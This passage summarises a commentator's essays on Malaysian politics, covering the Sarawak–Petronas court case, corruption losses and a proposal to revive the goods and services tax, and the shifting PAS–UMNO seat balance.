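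After Petronas and Sarawak both went to the Federal Court in early 2026, Amalina wrote an essay in which she saw more merit in a ruling than she had in 2024. She argued that private bargains reward the states with the most leverage, whereas a ruling would also apply to Sabah. Sabah, the other Malaysian state on Borneo, has similar grievances, though it did not sue. But she still thought a ruling could remove the ambiguity that had let federal and state arrangements coexist, and that many people in Sarawak might reject a defeat as illegitimate.

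Amalina's essay on corruption notes that Malaysian authorities recovered RM15.5 billion between 2023 and 2025, while the anti-corruption agency estimates that the country lost RM277 billion between 2018 and 2023. Her proposal, the most specific in these writings, is to bring back the goods and services tax, which the government abolished in 2018. At its peak it raised RM44 billion a year, less than the RM51 billion the government expected from the present sales and services tax in 2025, but she argues that it was harder to evade. She cites the finance ministry's statement that the shadow economy shrank from 30 to 20 per cent while the tax was in force. It lasted only about three years, so it is hard to know how much of the fall it caused.

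Her forecast about Parti Wawasan Negara will be easier to check. When PAS and UMNO formed an alliance in 2019, UMNO had 54 seats in parliament and PAS had 18. PAS now has 43 and UMNO 26, so UMNO would be the junior partner in a new alliance. Amalina acknowledges that Wawasan could gain real influence if it wins many seats of its own. The next general election is due by February 2028.
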